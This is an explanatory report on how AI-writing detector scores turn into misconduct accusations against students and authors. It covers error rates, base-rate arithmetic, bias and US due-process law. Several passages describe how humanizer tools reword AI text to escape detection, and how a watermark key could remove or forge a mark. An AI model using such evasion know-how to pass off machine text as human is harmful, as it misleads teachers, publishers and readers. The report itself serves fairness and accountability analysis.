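# Contestability Rights for People Accused by AI Detectors

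## How a detector score becomes an accusation

An AI detector estimates whether content such as an essay, a photograph or a voice recording came from an AI system or a person. Teachers, publishers and competition judges use detectors because chatbots now write fluent prose on almost any subject, and readers often cannot tell it from a person's. A detector's score can become the basis for an accusation of misconduct. Such an accusation is unusually hard to answer because the evidence is a number, and usually nobody outside the company that sells the detector can inspect how the software produced it. Contestability rights are procedural protections that let the accused contest the accusation with someone who has the power to drop it.

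Detectors are common in American schools. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a survey report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, found that 43% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 regularly used them in the 2024–25 school year. *College Faculty Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (Angehr, Bloem and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 3,000 US faculty in the summer of 2025 and found that a third had used AI to detect plagiarism or academic dishonesty, a somewhat wider category than AI-writing detectors. The share was 17 percentage points higher at colleges that admit everyone than at the most selective ones, so a student's chance of having their work run through a detector depends partly on where they study.

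Rules about what to do with the results are scarcer, so many teachers have a detector but no procedure for using it. In *84% of students use AI for homework* (DeJager, 2026), only about three in ten of the school staff surveyed in Wisconsin and elsewhere in the country said their district had a formal AI policy, though the sample was not nationally representative. *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) found that few US states' guidance for schools contained concrete strategies for preventing or detecting cheating.

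### From submission to sanction

When a student uploads an essay to a university that uses Turnitin, a company best known for plagiarism checking, the software returns a percentage and highlights the suspect passages. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report* defines the percentage as the amount of qualifying text that likely came from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A score of 45% is therefore an estimate that a machine wrote 45% of the qualifying text, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a 45% chance that the student cheated.

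Detectors also have a threshold, and they flag content as AI-made when the result is above it. Turnitin's threshold is 20%. Below that, the instructor sees an asterisk instead of a number because, according to Turnitin's *How to access the AI Writing Report*, lower results are less reliable and more likely to be false positives.

The instructor sees the AI report before the student does, and the student may never see it. At Arcadia University in the United States, only instructors and administrators can open the report by default because, the university says, someone should put the score in context before sharing it. Regent College London's *Using Turnitin to submit assessments* tells students that their work receives an AI score that they cannot see.

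What happens next depends on the instructor. Turnitin describes its score as a single data point for educators to weigh and warns schools against punishing a student on the score alone. Arcadia advises staff who believe a flagged essay is original to consider the drafting history or hold a short oral examination. This advice is sensible, but it leaves out students whose teachers believe the flag, and they need the same check more.

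If the instructor is not satisfied, they refer the case to a department head or an academic integrity office, or sometimes just enter a failing grade. After a referral, a person or panel decides whether the student is responsible. If so, the student receives a sanction, which can range from a lost mark to expulsion.

Five parties are involved in turning a score into an accusation. The vendor sells the detector and controls what others may know about it. The institution buys it and writes the rules. The accuser reads the score and acts on it, the accused has to answer, and the decision-maker, a person or panel, finds the accused responsible or not. In small cases, the accuser and the decision-maker are often the same lecturer. Responsibility is diffuse because the vendor leaves the judgement to the educator, who may rely on the vendor's score.

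According to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, the University at Buffalo requires instructors to have evidence beyond the detection software before it will find a student responsible. Because the rule applies only to findings, a final-year student there could still be accused over three assignments on the basis of Turnitin results, and she had to prove that she had not cheated.

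### Accusations outside education

In publishing, the sequence can be much shorter. In November 2026 the literary agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew a debut novel, *Wild Horse Country* by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, from sale to publishers. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026), a report on the news page of a company that sells AI writing software, traces the withdrawal to a British publisher's scan of the manuscript with Pangram, a commercial detector. The deals being cancelled reportedly include a two-book agreement in Germany.

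The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) reports that Mertens denies using AI and points to her drafts, handwritten notes and research. The agent had seen eleven of the drafts and a notebook of plotting plans. Her letter to colleagues, which Schmidt reposted on Substack, nonetheless concluded that "there is now a significant question-mark over the novel". She had learned of the concerns at nine that morning. The letter did not find that Mertens had used AI, but the doubt was enough to stop the sale. Schmidt also asked why Pangram had flagged the book when two other detectors had not.

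The accuser may even be a stranger. Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian novelist, lost a place on the long list for the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, after a pseudonymous account on X posted Pangram results that rated the novel 100% AI-generated. Orélien says the first draft dates from 2019 (Entangled Text, *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list*, 2026). The book's Canadian and French publishers stood by Orélien (Stargardter and Cheng, *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI*, Reuters, 2026).

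Freelance writers and entrants in art competitions face much the same risk. A client can stop sending work, or a judge can disqualify an entry, without giving a reason and with no office to refer the matter to.

### Where the suspicion comes from

An accusation of AI use can rest on a classifier, a watermark detector or a person's judgement. In each case the accused lacks some information, for a different reason.

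A classifier detector infers AI authorship from patterns in the text, without relying on an embedded mark. Its developers train a model to tell human and AI writing apart using many examples of both, and the model then scores new text by its resemblance to each. It can wrongly flag people whose writing resembles AI output. Keith Altman, a lawyer who represents accused students, told the ABA Journal that formal grammar, structured sentences and predictable phrasing can all trigger a flag.

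Vendors generally treat the model, its training examples and its exact settings as trade secrets, because competitors could copy them and cheats could use them to learn how to avoid detection. The second worry is weaker where anyone can buy the tool, because a cheat can already reword a text and rescan it until the flag disappears. Publishing the model would also not give the accused a reason in ordinary language. The model is a very large set of numbers, and although an expert might learn a good deal by running tests on it, it contains no written explanation of why a sentence is suspicious.

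A watermark detector looks for a hidden statistical signal that the AI system placed in its own output. When a chatbot writes, it usually has several acceptable choices for the next word. A watermarking system uses a secret number, called a key, to select which of those choices to favour. A single word doesn't reveal the watermark, but over a few hundred words the favoured choices appear more often than they would by chance, and anyone with the key can measure the excess. Image generators can add a similar signal by changing pixels too slightly for people to see.

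A watermark match is a different kind of evidence from a classifier's score, because a stiff prose style does not put a watermark into an essay and the designers can calculate how often a match would occur by chance. But the method catches only systems that add a watermark, and heavy rewording can remove it. The key has to stay secret because anyone who had it could remove the watermark from AI text, or add it to a human author's work to frame them. This secrecy protects innocent people as well as the vendor, which makes it harder to object to than a trade secret, but it still leaves the accused unable to check the result.

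The oldest source of suspicion is a person's judgement. A teacher thinks an essay does not sound like the student who handed it in, or a reader finds a novel's phrasing mechanical. In March 2026, readers on social media suspected that the novel *Shy Girl* was written with AI. The publisher Hachette then cancelled the US edition and stopped selling the book in Britain, according to *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a retelling of a *WIRED* article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The detector Pangram attributed about 78% of the text to AI. The author, Mia Ballard, denies writing with AI but says an editor used it to revise an earlier, self-published version, so whether a book involved "AI use" may depend on whose use is meant.

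Some accusers also give a chatbot the essay question and compare its answer with the student's. Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because competent answers to a narrow question tend to make similar points, and the same chatbot will word its answer differently on another day. Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a text is even less reliable. When Antony Haynes, a lawyer, asked ChatGPT about seven excerpts of his own writing from before the pandemic, it put the chance of AI authorship at 30% or more for every one.

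The reasoning behind a person's judgement is hidden, often because the accuser has never put it into words. No contract or key prevents its disclosure, so a decision-maker can ask the accuser which passages seemed wrong and what they expected instead. If a teacher starts to find the prose suspicious only after seeing a flag, that suspicion adds little to the flag. Corroborating evidence is evidence of AI use that does not depend on the detector, such as a citation to a book that does not exist.

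### The difference from plagiarism matching

Turnitin places its AI percentage in a tab of the report that also shows matches with existing sources, which invites readers to treat two different kinds of evidence as similar. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, draws the contrast in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, writing that with a copied paragraph "the source existed, the date existed", and the evidence held up in a hearing.

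Plagiarism software also makes mistakes, but the accused can see them. A student can open the matched source and show that the passage is a properly cited quotation or a stock phrase, or that the source appeared after the essay. The sentences highlighted by an AI detector don't link to another document, so a student can dispute the flag on its merits only by showing how they produced the work. Even that evidence is never conclusive, because software that records every keystroke cannot rule out that the writer was typing out a chatbot's text, as Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, points out.

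### Three rates

Most disputes over detectors involve three quantities. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that a detector flags as AI-made. The detection rate is the share of AI-made items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are AI-made.

Vendors advertise the false positive rate, which depends heavily on whether it is measured per sentence or per essay. The 4% rate that Turnitin acknowledged in 2023, for example, was for single sentences. But the accused wants to know how many of the people the tool flags are innocent. That depends on the false positive rate, the share of AI text the tool catches, and the base rate, which is the share of all submitted work that is AI-written. Nobody knows the base rate. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that Turnitin scored 19.4% of US student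 work above 80% AI. That figure is a rate of flags, so it includes human work flagged wrongly and omits AI text the detector missed.

### Contesting a decision

An accused person might ask for an explanation of the flag, or for the chance to contest the decision before someone who can change it. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two. An explanation describes how a system reached its result. A contest examines whether the people and systems involved followed the relevant rules in this case, and it has to lead to redress if they did not. For example, a vendor could tell a student that the essay's sentences were unusually uniform, but that explanation alone would not change the failing grade.

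The accused can also win without any explanation of the detector. The ABA Journal describes a law student accused of using AI for an appellate brief that had taken her eight weeks. She had extensive records of the work and her instructor's comments on it, and the school dismissed the case.

Aler Tubella and colleagues propose that organisations specify precisely what an automated system must do, and keep the inputs and software version behind each decision so that an examiner can check it later. Record-keeping suits detectors well, since vendors update their models and a scan repeated in March may not match the one from December. Specifications help less, because the researchers expect their approach to work best where the rules concern the system's own behaviour and depend little on the outside world. Who wrote an essay is a fact about the outside world, and a detector can run exactly as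 its makers intended and still be wrong about it.

A fair procedure therefore has to protect the accused at several points. Six protections cover most of what laws and institutional codes ask for, though few of them guarantee all six:

- Notice: the institution tells the accused which work is in question, which rule they may have broken and what the penalty could be, early enough for them to prepare.
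- Disclosure gives the accused the evidence and the information needed to answer it. Where the detector is confidential, a neutral examiner, meaning an independent expert who inspects or reruns it for both sides, may have to stand in for direct access.
- A chance to respond, in writing or in person, before anyone makes a finding. Mertens could show her agent eleven drafts, which counts for something, but she had no agreed test that the drafts could pass.
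- An impartial decision-maker, who is not the person who brought the accusation and has no stake in defending the software.
- Reasons, which set out the evidence behind the finding and how the decision-maker dealt with the reply. "The detector flagged it" is not enough.
- Appeal to someone who can overturn the result. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reported on a University of Houston-Downtown student who received an F over supposedly AI-generated work and got the decision reversed this way.

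## Working out how much a detector flag proves

A panel can give an accused student notice, reasons and an appeal and still reach the wrong decision because it misread the detector's flag. Interpreting a flag correctly takes some arithmetic.

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. If 20% of the essays are AI-written, the detector correctly flags 1,800 of the 2,000 AI essays and wrongly flags 80 of the 8,000 human ones, so 96% of its flags are right. If only 2% are AI-written, it correctly flags 180 of the 200 AI essays and wrongly flags 98 of the 9,800 human ones, so only 65% of its flags are right. More than a third of the flagged students are innocent in the second case because the base rate of AI-written essays is lower, even though the detector's error rates are the same.

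| AI-written essays | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 1,800 | 8 | 99.6% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 180 | about 10 | 95% |

When AI use is rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. In the 2% case, catching every AI essay would raise the share of correct flags only from 65% to 67%, while cutting false positives tenfold would raise it to 95%.

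The same calculation is quicker in odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the detector is to flag an AI essay than a human one, and here it is 90. With a 20% base rate, the odds of AI authorship before the flag are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the flag raises them to 22.5 to 1. With a 2% base rate, the flag raises the odds to only about 1.8 to 1.

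A panel can include other evidence in the same way. When it judges that a student's dated drafts are ten times more likely to exist if the student wrote the essay than if AI did, it divides the odds of AI authorship by ten. The probability then falls from 96% to 69% in the first case, and from 65% to about 16% in the second.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given who wrote the essay. A teacher's hunch is often not independent of the detector's flag, because both may be reactions to the same smooth prose. A hunch may also be weak evidence. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five admissions officers judge 100 essays, half of which the detector GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had classed 68% as AI-written, which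 in an evenly split sample is a likelihood ratio of about 2. Practised readers can do much better. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written Russian, cites a test in which five people who used chatbots daily made one error on 300 articles.

### Choosing a base rate

The base rate depends on what counts as AI use. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Do's article for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, cites the institute's 2026 student survey, which found that 94% of UK undergraduates use generative AI for assessed work, but only 12% put AI-generated text straight into what they submit, up from 3% in 2024. If the rule forbids only pasted-in text, 12% is the better starting point, though it may be too high because a student who has done this once may not do it in every essay. With a likelihood ratio of 90, a flag then means a 92%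 chance of AI authorship. At the 2024 figure of 3%, the chance is 74%.

The base rate of AI use is probably higher when a teacher scans only the essays that already look odd than when a university scans everything.

An institution can estimate the most false flags it should expect without knowing how many essays were AI-written. The expected number is highest if humans wrote every essay, in which case it equals the false positive rate times the number of essays. A department that scans 2,000 essays with a 1% false positive rate should therefore expect at most 20 false flags. If it got 400 flags, no more than about 5% of them are likely to be false, but if it got 40, half of them could be.

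Vanderbilt University in the United States did a version of this calculation before it switched off Turnitin's detector. Do recounts that the university had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, so a 1% false positive rate would mean about 750 false flags. That is the highest number to expect, because the rate applies only to human-written papers. If a fifth of the papers had been AI-written, the expected number would have been about 600.

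### One student, many essays

A 1% false positive rate applies to each essay, and a student may hand in 40 over a degree. The chance that an honest student gets through all 40 without a flag is 0.99 to the power of 40, or 67%, so the chance of at least one false flag is 33%. At a 0.1% rate, that chance is 4%. A second flag is also weaker evidence of a habit than it looks, because at a 1% rate about 6% of honest students would collect two or more.

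The calculation assumes that errors fall at random, and data from Isley and colleagues allow a rough check. They scanned applications to a US master's programme from 2020 to 2022, when applicants almost certainly weren't using chatbots. If "mixed" verdicts count as flags, Pangram wrongly flagged 2.8% of the 2022 essays. Each applicant submitted five essays, so random errors at that rate would give 13.2% of applicants at least one false flag. The actual figure was 11.9%, so the errors were only slightly concentrated among particular applicants.

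Some people's writing style may lead detectors to flag them wrongly more often than average. A student with a false positive rate of 5% would have an 87% chance of at least one false positive in 40 essays, and no one could tell this from the vendor's average rate.

### What a "100% AI" score measures

Pangram's score, like Turnitin's, is a share of the text, not the probability that the student cheated. According to NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference that used Pangram to screen papers, the software cuts a document into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags every window above 0.75, and the score is the percentage of windows flagged. A 300-word essay would therefore fill one window and could score only 0% or 100%. NeurIPS warned that a score of 100% does not mean that AI generated all of the text.

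The size of the window greatly changes the result. With the default setting, 28.2% of the submissions to the conference's position-paper track scored 100%. When the organisers cut the windows to about 100 words, only 2.2% did. The smaller windows also lowered the average score of ten papers that ChatGPT had written in full to 91%, so the drop doesn't show that the default was wrong.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that detection results for identical sentences changed when the surrounding text changed. Pangram also rated a published French article 93% human, although it openly included passages by ChatGPT.

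GPTZero estimates the probability that a document is human, AI-written or mixed, then reports the likeliest label with a confidence level. Even a real probability of this kind depends on the mix of human and AI text that the developers used, which may differ greatly from the mix in one classroom. Scores from different products aren't interchangeable either. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) looked for the cut-off that best separated human from AI text in each genre. Pangram's best cut-off ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels.

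A result of "100% AI" is a measurement of the text. The probability of guilt also depends on the detector's error rates, the base rate and whether the rules prohibited that use of AI.

### Accuracy on unedited text

The leading commercial detectors now make few mistakes on text that is wholly human or plainly AI-written.

Jabarian and Imas, at the University of Chicago, tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and CVs. They also had four AI models write matching passages. Epoch AI, a research group, ran the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial products on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established writers, all from before 2022. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of research papers. The table gives the share of human text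 that each detector wrongly flagged. The admissions figures leave out "mixed" verdicts.

| Test | Human text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages, six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages, three genres | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Isley and colleagues | admissions essays, 2020–22 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | – |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | – |

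The free detector, trained on output from the much older GPT-2 model, flagged 95% of the human-written passages at the middle setting. A teacher who picks a detector because it is free may get one that performs much more like this one than like Pangram.

A detector that makes no false flags on a sample of human texts could still have a true false positive rate as high as roughly three divided by the sample size, or about 0.15% for 1,992 passages and 0.6% for 495. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false flags by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, so the true rate for either could still be as high as about 1.5%. Many of these passages also came from public collections, and vendors may have trained on some of them.

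Turnitin, which many universities use, is missing from all of these comparisons. Good results for Pangram say nothing about it.

The AI text a detector misses also matters to the accused, because a lower detection rate means a smaller likelihood ratio. The three detectors in the Epoch AI test caught almost all the text that models wrote from a plain request for an essay or a story. When a model had five samples of an author's writing to imitate, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, and each missed about a quarter or more of the scientific prose.

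"Humanizers", programs that reword AI text to escape detection, can lower detection rates much more. Karr and colleagues ran AI rewrites of their abstracts through the humanizer Undetectable AI, and afterwards neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged more than about 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas tested a different humanizer, StealthGPT, and found that Pangram was largely robust to it but GPTZero missed around half or more of the reworded text in most genres. If every cheat used a humanizer that cut detection to 4%, the university with 2,000 AI essays would get 80 correct flags and 80 false ones. Half of the flagged students would then be innocent, even though the false positive rate had not changed.

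### Vendors' own figures and the Workado case

Vendors claim very low false positive rates. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) cites Turnitin's claim of a rate below 1% per document. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* quotes 0.51% from a newer Turnitin white paper and gives Pangram's own rate on academic essays as 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog, reports 1 in 10,000 from Pangram's audits. The two Pangram figures may differ because they cover different types of text. A test that produced no false flags would need to include about 75,000 human essays to support a rate of 1 in 25,000. Pangram may have tested that many, but the independent tests are far too small to confirm its rate.

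With Turnitin's 0.51% false positive rate, the 2% case would produce about 50 false flags and 180 correct ones, so 78% of flags would be right.

Some detectors have tested far below their advertised accuracy. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took action against Workado, which advertised its detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado claimed this accuracy for all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The agency alleged that the underlying model had been trained only for academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy. Testing showed about 53% accuracy on non-academic AI text.

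The settlement became final on August 28, 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025). It bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. Workado also had to email eligible customers about the order and must send the FTC compliance reports. The order binds only Workado, but a buyer can ask any vendor for the same kind of evidence.

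The case also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Accuracy combines missed AI texts with false flags, but only false flags fall on people who did nothing wrong. A detector that catches every AI text and wrongly flags 4% of human ones is 98% accurate on a test set that is half human and half AI. At the university, where only 2% of the 10,000 essays are AI-written, the same detector would produce 200 correct flags and 392 false ones, so about two in three flagged students would be innocent.

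### Edited and mixed text

All of this assumes that an essay was written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. Many essays are a mix, because students ask a chatbot to tidy their own prose, often with permission.

Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of each abstract and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten 2013–15 abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. For rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The researchers call the rewriting light editing, but their instructions allowed more than grammar correction, and they did not check how much the model changed.

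NeurIPS tested narrower edits by having GPT-5.5 edit ten passages of about 100 words from papers published in 2022. Pangram flagged none of the passages when the model corrected only spelling, punctuation and grammar, or polished individual sentences. It also flagged none in which AI had written the last 20% or less. Ten passages is a tiny sample, but the two results are compatible. Asking AI to fix the grammar leaves most of the student's words in place, while asking it to improve the prose may replace them, and students may not know how much difference that makes.

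How much a flag proves also depends on the language of the text. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles. It flagged 88% after two AI models, Mistral and Gemma 3, had lightly polished the articles.

Where an institution permits AI editing, students who used it are innocent and any flags on their essays are false. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 essays had permitted AI editing and that the detector flags 38% of them, as GPTZero did with the older abstracts. That adds 380 false flags, many more than come from the unaided writers. The share of flags that are correct falls from 96% to 80% in the 20% case, and from 65% to 28% in the 2% case. These numbers are only illustrative, since the detector may flag student essays at a different rate from journal abstracts. For a university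 that allows AI editing, the rate at which its detector flags edited essays is the most important one to know.

The "mixed" label is an especially weak basis for an accusation. In the pre-ChatGPT applications, Pangram's "AI" label wrongly flagged between 0.2% and 0.5% of applicants each year. Counting "mixed" as well raised the false-positive rate to between 6% and 12%.

### Whose writing detectors flag

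In the best-known study of unfairness in detectors, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors were almost perfectly accurate on essays by American eighth-graders.

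The likely reason was perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word. AI text tends to be predictable, and so does the prose of someone with a limited English vocabulary. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detection, reports that the average false positive rate fell to 11.6% when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and notes the irony that real AI help had made the essays look more human. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the reverse test, in which simpler vocabulary made the American pupils' essays look more like AI.

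These numbers are for 2023 tools, and later evidence is mixed. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken English tests, more often than others. This is good evidence about current commercial tools, but there were so few false flags that a modest gap would be hard to see. In contrast, *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen systems labelled essays by English learners as machine-written more often, and suggests that part of such gaps may come from the conditions in which learners usually write rather than from the learners themselves. *Who Writes What* (2025) also found that a writer's English level and language environment affected the results of most detectors it tested.

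*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers, comparing each manuscript before and after professional human editing instead of comparing different groups of people. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. Editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, so style affects these tools even when the author stays the same. But the study included no native speakers for comparison and no commercial detectors, so it can't show whether a university's product is biased.

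The 61% figure gives a university reason to test its own detector, but it doesn't estimate how often a current product will be wrong about its students. Flag rates for each group don't measure that either. In 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Isley and colleagues found no such gap in false flags before ChatGPT, so most of the difference is probably due to real AI use. Using a student's nationality to set the base rate would still be unfair, because it would count other people's conduct against them.

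The evidence on disabled writers is thinner. Autistic writers have often reported false accusations, and Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones, or 1.7% and 1.2% when every post was cut to 300 words. The gap is small but statistically significant. However, the researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum, and their only detector was OpenAI's 2019 tool for GPT-2, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current products. The study does not cover dyslexia or other disabilities. A student who relies on an AI writing aid because of a disability faces the separate problem of edited text.

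Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Because the survey counted accusations rather than detector flags, some of the difference may come from teachers. Flag rates also vary by subject. Among the recent abstracts in the Karr study, Pangram flagged 27% of those in theology and 2% of those in chemistry. Some of these abstracts may have been written with AI, so the number of false flags is unknown.

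### Why a second detector adds less than it seems

An accuser with one flag may run the essay through another detector for confirmation. If two detectors each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, both would flag a human-written essay once in 10,000 times. In the 2% case, more than 99% of double flags would be correct.

But detectors tend to make errors on the same essays. In Liang and colleagues' data, seven detectors had an average error rate of 61% on 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged about three of the same essays, but they all wrongly flagged 18. One reason may be that, as *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found, detectors trained on labelled examples largely pick up the same signal as those that only measure how typical the wording is for a language model.

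Suppose the second detector also flags half of the human essays that the first wrongly flags, and that both flag the same 85% of AI essays. The 2% case would then produce 170 correct double flags and 49 false ones, so 78% of double flags would be correct. That is better than the 65% for a single flag, but still far below 99%.

Real detectors disagree fairly often. On Karr and colleagues' abstracts, before any humanizing, Pangram and GPTZero had a kappa of 0.50 to 0.54. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), their kappa on 1,000 newspaper articles was higher, at 0.76, but GPTZero still labelled as human 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI. Requarth points out in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that four of that study's co-authors worked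 for Pangram.

Disagreement between detectors is useful to the accused. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero correctly cleared all 19 human passages that Originality.ai had flagged. An agent or panel with one flag and two clean results, as with Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's novel, should count the clean results too. Those results count for less if the author may have used a humanizer, because humanized text can pass one detector and fail another.

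An accuser who keeps trying detectors until one flags the text is more likely to accuse an honest writer. If three detectors each had an independent 1% false positive rate, an honest writer would have about a 3% chance of at least one flag. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking with several tools introduces confirmation bias rather than independent verification. This is right if the accuser reports only the flags. If the accuser commits to the tools in advance and reports every result, a second detector adds some evidence, though much less than a second witness would.

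### The figures to have before acting

Before an institution accuses anyone, it should have a few figures for the exact detector, version and settings it uses. The accused will need them too.

- The false positive rate per document, with the number and type of human texts behind it. If all that staff can quote is "98% accurate", or a rate per sentence, they don't have it.
- The detection rate, measured on AI text like the work it will scan, including text that someone has reworded to escape detection.
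- How often the detector flags help that the rules allow, such as grammar correction, polishing or translation. One warning sign is a run of flagged students who all turn out to have used a permitted tool.
- False positive rates for its main groups of students and subjects. An institution that has only counted flags per group can't tell bias from real differences in AI use.
- The number of pieces it scanned and the number flagged. Many institutions will know how many students they accused but not how many essays they scanned, and without that they can't even set the ceiling on false flags.
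- A range for the base rate, with a reason for it. If a flag is convincing at 20% and doubtful at 2%, the panel should know that.

A university can run its own test of a detector's false positive rate on essays that its students submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as Isley and colleagues did with applications. If the detector flagged none of about 300 old essays, that would support a rate below 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 essays with no flags. The university should check privacy law before uploading the essays and repeat the test whenever the software changes.

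## Finding the procedure that United States law requires

A panel can read a detector flag correctly and still break the law, because the law mostly concerns how the panel reached its decision. In the United States, the procedure an accused person can demand depends first on whether the accuser is a public body. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking away anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Courts treat the actions of public school districts and state universities as actions of the state, so the amendment binds them. It doesn't bind private universities, publishers or companies, and public funding rarely changes that. In Rendell-Baker v. Kohn (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school with at least 90% public funding was not acting for the state when it dismissed staff.

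| Accuser | What the accused can rely on | What a court usually checks |
|---|---|---|
| Public school or state university | The Constitution, the institution's own rules, state law | Whether the notice and hearing were adequate for the penalty |
| Private school or university | The institution's own rules, the contract with the student, and in some states a general duty of fairness | Whether it followed its rules and had a rational basis |
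| Private employer | The employment contract, a union agreement if there is one, discrimination law | Whether the dismissal broke one of these |
| Client, publisher or competition | The contract or the competition's rules | Whether the accuser broke them |

### Public schools and universities

The basic rule comes from Goss v. Lopez (1975). During a period of unrest, school administrators in Columbus, Ohio, had suspended students for up to ten days without a hearing. One student, Dwight Lopez, said he had only been standing by while others damaged a lunchroom. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the students. It treated their right to schooling under Ohio law as property, and their good name, which a suspension for misconduct could damage, as a matter of liberty.

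For a suspension of ten days or less, Goss requires the school to tell the student the charge. If the student denies it, the school must explain its evidence and listen to the student's side, normally before the suspension starts. All of this can happen in one short conversation. The Court did not require lawyers, witnesses or cross-examination for these suspensions, but it said that longer ones and expulsions may call for more formal procedures. A teacher who tells a student only that "the software flagged you" has arguably stated the charge without explaining the evidence.

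Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) supplies the method for deciding how much more procedure a heavier penalty needs. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without first getting a hearing. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the official decision affects;
- the risk that the current procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce the risk;
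- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would cost.

Eldridge lost, partly because the decision rested on standard reports by medical specialists and the agency let claimants see everything it had relied on. A confidential detector compares badly in both respects. The Court also said that the risk of error should be judged by the general run of cases, not by rare exceptions, which helps institutions. A good estimate of how many flagged students are innocent is therefore stronger evidence than one sympathetic student's false flag.

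Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz (1978) limits the procedure students can expect when the dispute is about the quality of their work. The university dismissed Charlotte Horowitz, a medical student, shortly before graduation. Her teachers had criticised her clinical performance, attendance and hygiene, and warned her that she might not graduate. They also had seven practising physicians assess her. The Supreme Court held that the university did not owe her a hearing. It reasoned that an academic judgement is more subjective than a finding that a student broke a rule, and that a hearing is poorly suited to testing it.

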